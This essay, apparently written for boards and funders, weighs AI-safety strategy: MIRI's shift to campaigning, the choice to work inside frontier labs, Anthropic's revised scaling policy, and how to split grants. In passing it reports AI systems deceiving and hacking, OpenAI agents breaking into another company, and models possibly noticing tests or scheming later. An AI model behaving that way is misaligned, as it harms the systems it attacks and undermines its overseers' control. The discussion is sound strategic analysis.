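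The team then helped write a draft treaty, which MIRI published with the book, and developed it into the longer draft agreement of November 2025. The team's researchers took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. One of them, Aaron Scher, was on an expert panel that advised the United Nations on checking whether countries comply with an AI agreement. In 2026 the team had six papers accepted at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

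MIRI also started a daily news service, AI StopWatch. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), it covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for the other subjects will then consider the long-term danger. AI StopWatch's *Against the AI framing multiverse* explains that the founders wanted a site for people without contacts in the industry, such as a writer's own mother or member of Congress.

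In November 2026, MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign that asks people to refuse the risks of superintelligence, and they plan to show its video in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) pointed out that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone, so viewers learn only that extinction would be bad. Someone else thought the video was fine, because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI could kill everyone. MIRI could settle this cheaply by showing the video to a few hundred people and asking them afterwards what superintelligence is.

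### Who paid for it

MIRI didn't know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund campaigning. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to end the year with $10 million. Its median forecast for spending in 2026 was $8 million. It needed another $6 million to have two years of spending in reserve, so in December it held its first fundraiser in six years.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, bringing the total to $3.4 million. More than half of the donors were new, but they gave only 38 per cent of the money from individuals.

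In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says the fundraiser and these two gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Adding all three to the expected $10 million gives about $26 million, enough for more than three years of spending at $8 million a year.

Only 11 per cent of the new money came from the 350 donors. MIRI is financially secure for now, but a few wealthy supporters could decide whether it remains so. Opponents of a public campaign may also point out who pays for it.

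In early December 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's updates page included no budget for 2027 and no new fundraiser, so its plans for 2026 are probably the best guide to 2027. MIRI intended to produce less new material, give more help to people who were already warning their own audiences, and respond faster to the news.

### Staff, spokespeople and lobbying

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to hire people who write extremely well, use only valid arguments and share its view of AI. It could easily find candidates with one or two of these qualities, but few with all three. It thought good writers could learn about AI risk more easily than people who understood the risk could learn to write well. One of the people it hired, who had taught high school for nineteen years, wrote *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*.

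By the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. It still needed one person to follow AI news and coordinate responses, another to keep in touch with allies, and a third to measure which arguments worked. An organisation making the same move should probably fill the last role first, because otherwise it may spend two years repeating an unpersuasive message.

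MIRI also depended too much on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited. It wanted a spokesperson other than him, but Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers still handled most of its meetings with officials. The researchers' role suggests that an institute needn't replace all its technical staff. Someone who understands AI chips can explain to a government how inspectors would count them, even if that person would do poorly in a talk show interview.

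MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it can't support candidates for office and can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Many charities choose to follow a spending formula, under which one that spends $8 million a year can use about $550,000 of it for lobbying, and at most a quarter of that for urging the public to contact legislators. Asking people to support a particular bill generally counts as lobbying, but explaining the dangers of AI doesn't in itself.

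MIRI works closely with organisations that have more freedom to lobby. A board could also set up a separate advocacy organisation, although donations to it usually wouldn't be tax-deductible. The board should do this before an incident makes politicians eager for proposals, because a new organisation needs time to hire staff and raise money.

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI ruled out investing in protests, which it thought other groups did better. By June 2026 it was advertising a march in its newsletter and asking supporters to contact their representatives about an international halt. These activities took far fewer resources than organising a protest movement, but a charity should take legal advice before making such appeals.

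### Whether warnings speed up AI

Some critics think MIRI's warnings helped create the companies it now wants to stop. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate general AI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to say this about a critic, and DeepMind and OpenAI might have found other supporters without him.

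Still, a warning could lead to a new company. Someone who hears that AI will be enormously powerful and that careless people may build it can conclude that a more careful person should build it first. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Coxon described similar reasoning when he said that some developers continue because they consider their rivals less responsible.

A board can estimate how much acceleration would outweigh a campaign's benefits. Anna, the hypothetical pessimist who thinks a long slowdown would help a great deal, estimates that her $10 million campaign would add 0.24 points to the chance of survival. She also estimates that each month AI arrives sooner would subtract 0.2 points, so the campaign would do more harm than good if it brought AI more than 1.2 months closer. Ben, who expects a slowdown to help much less, gets the same limit because his estimates of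 the campaign's benefit and the harm from each lost month are both one sixth of Anna's.

Helping to found a frontier company could easily accelerate AI by more than 1.2 months, but one more warning today is much less likely to, because investors and engineers have already heard of superintelligence. However, MIRI is now talking to governments, and those governments could start a race of their own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that superintelligence is near and wants the United States to reach it first. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in a published reply that the US government should instead lead an alliance to halt progress.

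MIRI argues that superintelligence would kill everybody, including the people who built it. A government that believes this has no reason to race, but officials might remember only that superintelligence would be powerful, which is a strong reason to race. MIRI can't control what they remember. After a briefing, though, it could ask them what they think their country should do. If many of them say "build it first", the briefing is making things worse.

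### Failure and backlash

The public became much more concerned about AI in September 2026, but mostly for reasons outside MIRI's control. A columnist wrote in The New York Times' *El mundo está hablando de los peligros de la IA* (2026) that Coxon's resignation had achieved what years of worried opinion essays and AI summits had not. Coxon's announcement had more than 170 million views within days. He thought people responded because they had seen the recent cyberattacks by AI systems. Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* is less sympathetic and attributes much of the attention to the fact that fear sells.

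Events and insiders, rather than campaigns, seem to persuade people. MIRI's best reply is that a campaign can prepare for such events. In January 2024 it wrote that early groundwork might be useful if a serious AI accident later alarmed politicians. MIRI had a detailed draft agreement ready ten months before Coxon resigned, but its reply is a good one only if governments use the draft.

The US government has so far not agreed to the binding halt on AI development that MIRI wants. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the danger from AI and said that the Senate had not seriously discussed it. In September President Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax. The White House's accord with AI companies is a much smaller step than a halt. It is voluntary, although the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points out that it allows for its measures to be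 made law later.

A backlash has also begun. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz describes personal attacks in October on people and groups connected with AI safety, which he thinks are meant to turn the public against them. The main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has long funded work on AI risk. A lawsuit accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The attacks and the lawsuit both followed calls for restraint from the companies, so they aren't good evidence about MIRI's campaign. But if one political party comes to see a slowdown as its opponents' cause, a treaty could become less likely.

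A campaign can reduce this danger by working through people the public doesn't associate with AI safety. In October more than 60 popular online creators launched Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Attacks on effective altruism probably won't do much to discredit someone viewers know from science videos. MIRI's plan to help people who already have an audience makes sense for the same reason.

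Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it declined. It argued that other groups already seek compromises, and that many people in them privately agree with MIRI but say something milder in public. It also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only a full explanation of the danger would justify the drastic measures it proposes. MIRI accepts that it may lose some invitations by being blunt. Bluntness is reasonable for one organisation among many, but if every group adopted it, nobody would be left to negotiate the smaller laws that governments might accept now.

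### Credibility after leaving research

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, added a dissenting note to the strategy update. She supported some work on policy and communications in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run. She wanted MIRI to develop safety standards and produce technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected this to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

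MIRI's governance papers follow part of her advice. They help with questions such as how to verify a halt, but they don't provide new evidence that alignment is hard. For that, MIRI relies mostly on older arguments and other people's experiments.

That could become a serious weakness if alignment seems to improve. A reader of the strategy update worried that a few years of apparent progress, whether real or not, would damage MIRI's credibility so much that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Results like those of Anthropic's experiments, in which automated researchers fixed ten known alignment failures, could have this effect. One of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. This is honest, but a less certain organisation could say that nobody has yet shown how to make superintelligence safe, a claim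 that would remain true through a good deal of progress.

Critics also question MIRI's forecasting record. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one quoted Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine. Collier objected that Yudkowsky once expected people to write advanced AI by hand and was sceptical of neural networks, yet reached the same conclusions after neural networks became dominant. A MIRI employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument, and compared the situation to a game against a strong chess program, where nobody can predict each move but it's easy to predict who will win.

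A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy argued reasonably that a theory of how AI will end in catastrophe should imply something about the next few years. Climate scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing tomorrow's weather, but their theories also imply something about 2040 and 2070. The employee said that MIRI had long expected the deception and hacking now seen in AI systems. To convince outsiders of this, MIRI could publish dated predictions about the next generation of models, including some that its critics would bet against. Campaigners need such a record more than mathematicians do, because politicians can check predictions even when they can't check the theory behind them.

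Moving to campaigning also means losing research. Another reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought their failures were weak evidence about whether it could be solved. Physicists searched for the ether for decades before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. MIRI could therefore fail in politics and still do harm by convincing talented people that research is hopeless. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years will worry less about this, since breakthroughs that depend on a new way of thinking are hard to produce by a deadline.

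### Evidence that the shift worked

Donors in the fundraiser discussion asked MIRI which of its projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee called the book and the early work on agent foundations clear successes, and said an ambitious research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI prefers donors who will let it try unusual things without justifying each one in detail. That is reasonable for small experiments, but less so for a strategy that takes up most of an $8 million budget.

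A treaty is too rare and distant to be the only measure of a campaign's success. Anna would switch from campaigns to research if $10 million raised the chance of a long slowdown by less than about 0.4 percentage points. By that standard, an $8 million budget has to raise it by about 0.3 points. Nobody can observe a change that small, so a board has to look for earlier signs and decide in advance how much weight to give each.

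Suppose a board initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its campaign is working. The table gives invented estimates of how likely the board would be to see each of three signs within two years.

| Sign | If the campaign works | If it doesn't | Belief after seeing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The media discuss extinction from AI more often | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Legislators whom the group briefed introduce a bill based on its proposals | 50% | 15% | 59% |
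| A government circulates a draft agreement that uses the group's text | 20% | 1% | 90% |

More media coverage would be weak evidence, because coverage would probably have increased after 2026 anyway. The bill is more useful, and if two years pass without one, the board's belief should fall to about 20 per cent. A government draft would be excellent evidence, but its absence would lower the belief only to 26 per cent, so the board shouldn't wait for one before reconsidering.

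Surveys can help if they compare the right people. MIRI has promoted a survey that measured the views of a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and they may change their minds again within a month. An organisation could run a stronger test by briefing a random 50 of 100 congressional offices in the spring and the other 50 in the autumn. Before the second round, somebody from outside the organisation could ask all 100 what they thought about an AI treaty. If the offices already briefed were no more interested than the others, the organisation should change the briefing or spend the money on something else.

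## Deciding whether to work inside or with frontier companies

Pessimism about alignment can support either working at frontier companies or opposing them. MIRI wants governments to stop these companies from building superintelligence, while Evan Hubinger, who also fears that AI could kill everyone, works for one of them. A safety method protects nobody unless the company that builds superintelligence uses it, so a pessimist may want to work there. But if nobody finds a method in time, the staff will have helped that company cause the catastrophe.

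Outside organisations face a similar choice when a company offers them early access to a model, a contract to test it or a seat on a committee.

### The case for working with them

The most practical reason to work inside or with a frontier company is access to the strongest models. Many of the behaviours that worry researchers don't appear in small models. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay about the state of AI safety, called studying them without a frontier model "hard-mode". Companies also publish some findings late or not at all, so an outsider may spend months discovering something a company already knows. Even *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises everyone against joining a frontier company, praises Anthropic and Google DeepMind for landmark safety research.

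People inside a frontier company may also influence how it trains its models and when it releases them. Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers can do a lot without waiting for governments, including slowing down when necessary.

Others join a company because they think it is more careful than its rivals and want it to build superintelligence first. The value of this depends on how much difference care makes. Anna, the hypothetical pessimist, gives humanity a 2 per cent chance of survival without a long slowdown. Suppose she thinks a careful company has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and that humanity's chance is 4 per cent if it does and 1 per cent if a rival does. Making the careful company one percentage point more likely to finish first then adds only 0.03 points to the chance of survival without a slowdown, or 0.027 points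 to the overall chance. By Anna's estimate, losing a month lowers the overall chance by 0.2 points, so helping the company does more harm than good if it brings superintelligence more than about four days closer.

Anna would gain more by improving the careful company's methods. Raising its chance of success from 4 to 5 per cent adds 0.3 points overall, or 0.9 if its rivals adopt the method and also improve by a point. Someone who agrees with Anna about the odds of a slowdown might give the careful company a 70 per cent chance of success and its rivals 30 per cent. For that person, each extra point on the careful company's chance of finishing first is worth 0.36 points, 13 times as much as for Anna. So helping a careful company to win makes most sense to people who aren't very pessimistic.

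### The case against

Safety staff can help a company compete as well as make its models safer. According to *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, companies favour research that improves their products, and can even use tests of dangerous capabilities as targets for improving models. The usual example of safety research that improved products is RLHF, which helped make chatbots usable. The essay concludes that refusing to work directly on capabilities isn't enough, because most safety work at these companies enables or excuses the next model. This argument is less convincing for research a company would struggle to sell, such as a study showing that its own model deceives people.

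Safety staff also bring prestige to the companies that employ them. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) said that people who send talented engineers to OpenAI and Anthropic should count this prestige as a harm. It argued that the companies would use alignment work to look responsible, which could help them avoid stricter rules and attract other idealistic researchers.

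Working with a company can also make people reluctant to criticise it. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that he once downvoted a post about the alignment community's failure to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Rereading it years later, he was horrified at how sycophantic he had been. He also searched for public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and found only an endorsement of its safety team. Formal rules add to the problem, since staff often need permission to speak to the media and may have signed agreements not to take research insights elsewhere.

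Money makes it harder to judge whether the work is still worthwhile. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will change their beliefs, and overestimate how much they themselves will change other people's. The commenter adds that everyone's net influence on everyone else must add up to zero. Individuals can still differ, since a chief scientist may influence a thousand colleagues who barely influence the chief scientist, but a new recruit should expect to be influenced more than they influence others.

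### Anthropic's share of the talent

Anthropic is the most important case because so many people who worry about AI work there. *Have we already lost?* claimed in April 2026 that Anthropic employed a majority of the field's "skill-weighted" talent, whereas in 2024 it had the largest share of any organisation but not a majority. Skill-weighting counts a very able researcher for more than an average one.

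According to the essay, it isn't clearly bad that most of the field's best people work at Anthropic. If the plan is for Anthropic to get far enough ahead to use slower, safer methods, it needs the staff. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, uses additional people badly or lets profit affect its reasoning, most of the field's best people are caught up in the same mistake. The essay adds that the AI safety community no longer really exists independently of Anthropic.

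One reader called that an exaggeration, because many safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic. Another thought the claim was false for governance, policy and public opinion but quite plausible for technical work. A third wondered whether the essay meant that only organisations close to a frontier company can now affect what happens, and added that being close increases an organisation's influence but doesn't show whether that influence is good or bad.

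The claim is also hard to check because the result depends on how researchers are weighted. Suppose Anthropic has 100 safety researchers and everyone else has 250. Anthropic then employs 29 per cent of them, but if each of its researchers counts as three of the others, its share rises to 55 per cent. Although the essay is one informed person's impression, written very quickly, it is a good reason for a funder to ask how many of its grantees hope to work at Anthropic or depend on it for access to models.

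### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets conditions for building and releasing stronger models. The first version, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards at each higher level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the accompanying pledge to temporarily stop training more powerful models if Anthropic's AI advanced faster than the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

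Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) says the old policy had achieved several things. It had pushed the company to develop safeguards against biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and governments had begun to require something like them. But Anthropic gives four reasons why the policy couldn't continue unchanged:

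- **Competition.** If one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.
- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. A laboratory trial takes so long that stronger models are available by the time it ends.
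- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act. They had moved slowly, and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost.** One company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND says that the highest level of security for a model's parameters isn't currently possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic uses its rivals' behaviour to justify taking a high risk, it must explain the comparison and say what it has done to encourage regulation.

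Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken its word. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the new version for Anthropic, replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He had earlier written that such commitments could include an escape clause that applied if a company that ignored them was close to building more capable models. The first critic answered that Anthropic could have put that condition in the policy. Hubinger said the approach had always depended on governments turning it into regulation, which was now extremely unlikely.

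Critics can fairly ask why the first version didn't mention the competitive problem, which is real but was as easy to foresee in 2023 as in 2026. Another critic pointed out that Dario Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, as would Karnofsky through his marriage. Their financial interest is a good reason to want someone else to assess their arguments, though it doesn't refute them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

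Anthropic's pledge lasted about two and a half years, and the company withdrew it before its models reached the levels at which the pledge would have been hardest to keep. A board doesn't need to decide whether Anthropic acted in bad faith to see the risk of relying on such pledges. If a voluntary pledge has a 20 per cent chance of disappearing each year, it has only a 41 per cent chance of lasting four years.

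### Burning a lead or dropping out

The new policy keeps a limited promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In Carlsmith's terms, it would be burning its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it also promises to match their safety, delaying if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains commitments related to competitors.

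Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, as many pessimists expect. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one index of general ability and was three points behind on another. With a gap that small, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close.

A worried company's other choice is what Carlsmith calls "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even though it will fall behind. He lists several possible reasons. The company may refuse to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will do it anyway. It may want to reduce the pressure on its rivals slightly, or to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. It could also continue its safety research and give the results away, though it would lose the frontier models that make some of this research possible.

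Anna can estimate that if the careful company dropped out and its one-in-three chance of finishing first passed to its rivals, humanity's chance of survival without a slowdown would fall from 2 to 1 per cent, lowering its overall chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points. She should still want the company to drop out if that would delay superintelligence by more than four and a half months, or make a long slowdown about two percentage points more likely. The second effect is easier to imagine, because rivals could hire the company's engineers and soon make up for the lost work, but a government would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up billions in revenue because it thought its own product was too dangerous.

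### Resigning, refusing and joining the board

Individuals can drop out too. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had been there for four months and would have had to stay for six to receive any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what would happen as competition increased. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

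Coxon's case is some evidence against a common doubt about whether insiders can raise the alarm effectively. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that companies will show their most sensitive information only to senior staff, that a whistleblower gets only one chance, and that there may be no moment when the danger is obvious to outsiders. Coxon was 27 and new to the company, but he mainly described what his colleagues believed, which didn't require a secret document or a moment of obvious danger. Hubinger then said publicly that Coxon was correct.

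His resignation also did less harm to safety than a safety researcher's would, because losing a pretraining researcher makes the company slightly worse at building powerful models. A safety researcher may be the person most likely to notice that something is wrong.

Another proposal that month was that worried employees should refuse to do harmful work and let the company decide whether to fire them, rather than resign. *What the pro-democracy movement knows about quitting*, which sorts the options open to company staff, attributes the proposal to someone called Kabir. The argument was that firing someone for following their conscience would get more press coverage than a resignation, and that colleagues would see whether their managers meant what they said about safety. A company can also replace someone who resigns with a person who has fewer scruples.

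Critics replied that the company probably wouldn't fire staff who refused. It could instead give them unimportant work and wait for a mistake that justified dismissal. A resignation is visible, but outsiders can't tell whether someone who stays is still refusing. Companies also rarely ask safety staff to do anything obviously wrong. Refusal therefore seems most useful to someone with a specific objection, such as an engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test. The attention Coxon received suggests that resigning can work well for someone who objects to the race in general, although few resignations will attract as much.

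The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. He also sits on its Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer (*Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI*, 2026). Sizov (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

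Christiano is as pessimistic as many people who refuse to work with OpenAI. He puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and says that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce this to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he thinks it could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He says his decision is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

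| Choice | What the person gives up | What they can do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign and speak out (Coxon) | Job, shares and access | Criticise freely | The public loses interest and the company carries on |
| Refuse harmful work (Kabir's proposal) | Promotion, perhaps the job | Influence colleagues | Managers move them to work that doesn't matter |
| Join the safety committee (Christiano) | Some independence | Question managers and take part in release decisions | The company gains prestige and releases the same models |

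So far, Christiano's board seat hasn't stopped him from speaking publicly about AI risk. He gave his November lectures on the risk of a takeover while on the board, though he spoke only for himself. He isn't an OpenAI employee, and he has his own institute to run if he leaves. A safety researcher who depends on the company for a salary, shares and the right to publish has much less freedom, so his example supports having independent board members more than it supports taking a job there.

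### Conditions for an outside organisation

An outside organisation can set its terms before it starts work, while the company still wants something from it. Anthropic's rules for external reviews of its risk reports are a useful model. Reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and those conducting the review must have no close personal relationships with its staff.

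The rules also have gaps. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it has to commission a review only if it judges a model to be highly capable and the public report leaves out important information. The review may appear after the company's leaders have made their decision. A testing organisation should therefore ask for access early enough to report before a release. Its contract should let it publish after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and list the kinds of detail the company may remove. If the company removes something that affects the conclusion, the organisation should be free to say so.

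Freedom to criticise should go beyond the project. Anthropic has promised that its agreements with staff won't stop them raising safety concerns or disclosing that such agreements exist. An outside group can ask for the same promise in its own contract. It will also find criticism easier if it doesn't need the company's money. If a group gets 60 per cent of its income from one company, both sides will know that losing the contract would force it to dismiss much of its staff. METR, which tests frontier models, aims to have as few conflicts of interest as possible so that it can act as a counterweight to the companies.

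The organisation should also decide in advance when it would leave. A board could choose events such as these:

- The company blocks or delays an important finding.
- It releases a model after the testers report that they can't judge its safety, as OpenAI did with Astra.
- It withdraws a safety commitment on which the cooperation depended. Anthropic may publish a change to its policy on the day the change takes effect, so a partner should ask for notice.

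Cooperation can also fail without any such event, if the company stays on good terms with its testers but never acts on their findings. Suppose Anna runs a testing group whose reputation helps a company recruit staff and reassure regulators, and so brings dangerous AI three days closer each year. That subtracts 0.02 points a year. If the group's findings add 0.2 points in any year when they change how the company trains or releases a model, they have to do so at least one year in ten to offset the loss. Anna should keep a record of the decisions the group has changed, and ask someone who doesn't work with the company to review it each year.

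## Funding and planning when pessimists disagree about direction

A foundation that accepts the pessimistic view can't just fund everyone who shares it, because some pessimists think others are making things worse. If it funds work that one group considers vital and another considers harmful, some of its grants may undo the work of others. So it has to find out why they disagree before it divides its budget.

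### One project, opposite verdicts

In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, someone who makes small grants explains why they mostly won't fund interpretability. They expect it to show people enough about how models work to build deadly AI before it shows them enough to align AI. They also think funders have put far too much money into evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. In their view, an evaluation can warn people but can't make a superintelligence safe, a model may notice the test, and the work helps make AI more capable. Other people who fear extinction have spent years building up both fields.

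Two pessimists with the same P(doom) can disagree about whether to fund a project even if they agree about what it would do. Suppose an interpretability project would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival but bring dangerous AI one month closer. Anna counts a lost month as a loss of 0.2 points, so she values the project at −0.1 points. Ben counts it as a loss of 0.03 points, so he values the project at +0.07. Ben would therefore fund the project, while Anna would pay to stop it.

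Campaigners disagree in a similar way. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that people advised his campaign group, ControlAI, to talk about current issues instead of extinction. The group ignored this advice and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 have supported its campaign for binding regulation. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, but weaker evidence that they will pass a law, since supporting a campaign is easy.

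A commenter on *Have we already lost?* worries that vague public anger at AI could make it harder to pass laws that would reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who shares this worry might fund ControlAI, which talks about extinction directly, but not a campaign about jobs or electricity prices.

### The plan of 2024

Many people in AI safety did once share a rough plan. *Have we already lost?*, a series from April 2026, describes it from the inside, since its author had helped write an early proposal for companies' safety policies. As the author understood it in mid-2024, the plan had three steps:

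1. Buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise that they would stop if tests found dangerous capabilities. (A less popular option was for one company to get many months ahead and spend its lead on safety.)
2. Use that time to build AI that makes researchers two or three times as productive, and keep it under control with whatever methods work at that level.
3. Turn the AI's help into technical and political solutions for superintelligence.

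The plan's supporters assumed that nobody could halt AI soon, but that companies might accept conditional promises. They also assumed that people couldn't solve alignment in time without AI's help, but could describe the technical problems clearly enough for fairly weak systems to work on them. They put money and careers into Anthropic, evaluations, methods for controlling current models, and early interpretability work that AI might later take over. The third step was the hardest, but they put the least effort into it and many hoped to improvise it, so it was the vaguest part of the plan.

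One reader objected that this was the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. The reader said that Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had put much of its work into making sure people could also pursue other plans.

*Have we already lost?* judged that the first step was failing by April 2026. It reported that other companies' safety policies were looser than Anthropic's, that many didn't mention withdrawing a model, and that xAI had plausibly broken its own. Anthropic had also weakened its original policy. Meanwhile, AI was improving so fast that almost complete automation of coding by 2028 couldn't be ruled out. The second and third steps therefore had less time than the plan's supporters had hoped.

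Ambitious technical research had not produced a big success to make up for this. Much of the field's best talent had gone to Anthropic. The US government explicitly opposed "AI safety", had reversed earlier policies and was antagonising allies whose help an international agreement would need. It had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the author considered a failed negotiating tactic.

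The author also called the administration stupid and corrupt. A reader replied that nobody can solve a national coordination problem if half the voters believe the people proposing the solution hate them.

### Why the author still answers no

*Have we already lost?* argues that the AI safety community has not passed the point after which catastrophe is likely and out of its control. One reason is that hardly anyone in the AI companies or in government wants to die. American voters also distrust the industry, though mostly because of jobs and electricity, and most of the government institutes and company safety teams that existed in 2024 have survived.

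Warnings have also become easier to believe. In 2024 researchers mostly showed that they could trick a chatbot into doing something undesirable. By April 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos from the public because people could use it to break into software.

The author was also encouraged that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power. This made it more plausible that a careful company could get ahead and then use up its lead on safety work. But the company would need to be months ahead to do that, and Anthropic had only caught up.

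Improvised alignment methods had kept working on stronger models than some people expected. The author had seen no AI systems pursuing coherent goals of their own and no attempts to sabotage the companies' work. One reader replied that this was at best consistent with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, in which systems begin to scheme only later. If optimists and pessimists both expected good behaviour at this stage, observing it is little evidence for either view. The evidence became even less reassuring that summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked into another company.

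The author's most unusual argument was that European leaders might take drastic action if convinced that American AI was a catastrophic risk, since European countries had already sent troops to Greenland to defend it against the United States. One reader answered that there were only about 200 troops, apparently without heavy equipment. Another asked what a European leader could do to slow Anthropic down, and suggested that the Netherlands could stop supplying chip-making machines. That would be a powerful measure, but no European government has shown much interest in it.

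The three parts of the series explain why the old plan weakened and why there is still hope, but they don't include a new plan, so a board could agree with all of it and still not know what to fund.

### Alignment research as a label

Richard Ngo thinks the problem extends beyond one failed plan. In *What just happened?* he says he tried to rescue the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research, but gave up. He now sees no widely used definition under which "alignment research", let alone "AI safety", is robustly good for the world. He still considers the alignment problem extremely important, and thinks most progress on it comes from people close to the field. But he no longer promotes the field as a whole or trusts its consensus about which research will help.

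If he is right, a funder can't rely on the label and has to judge each project. Suppose it backs 100 equally expensive alignment projects, of which 60 each do one unit of good and 40 each do one unit of harm. The net benefit is 20 units. If the funder could identify and reject half of the harmful projects, the net benefit would double to 40 units and its spending would fall by 20 per cent.

Ngo would judge research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity. He doesn't think generosity is good evidence of integrity, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who donated heavily and turned out to be a fraud. He puts more weight on whether people have criticised someone powerful when few others would.

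This is awkward for a foundation, because it is itself powerful. It can at least ask its grantees for criticism and check, after a few years, whether the harshest critics kept their grants as often as the others.

### Where the money goes

In practice, a few dozen people settle many of these disagreements by deciding what to fund. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants and would soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be about $17–33 million each on average.

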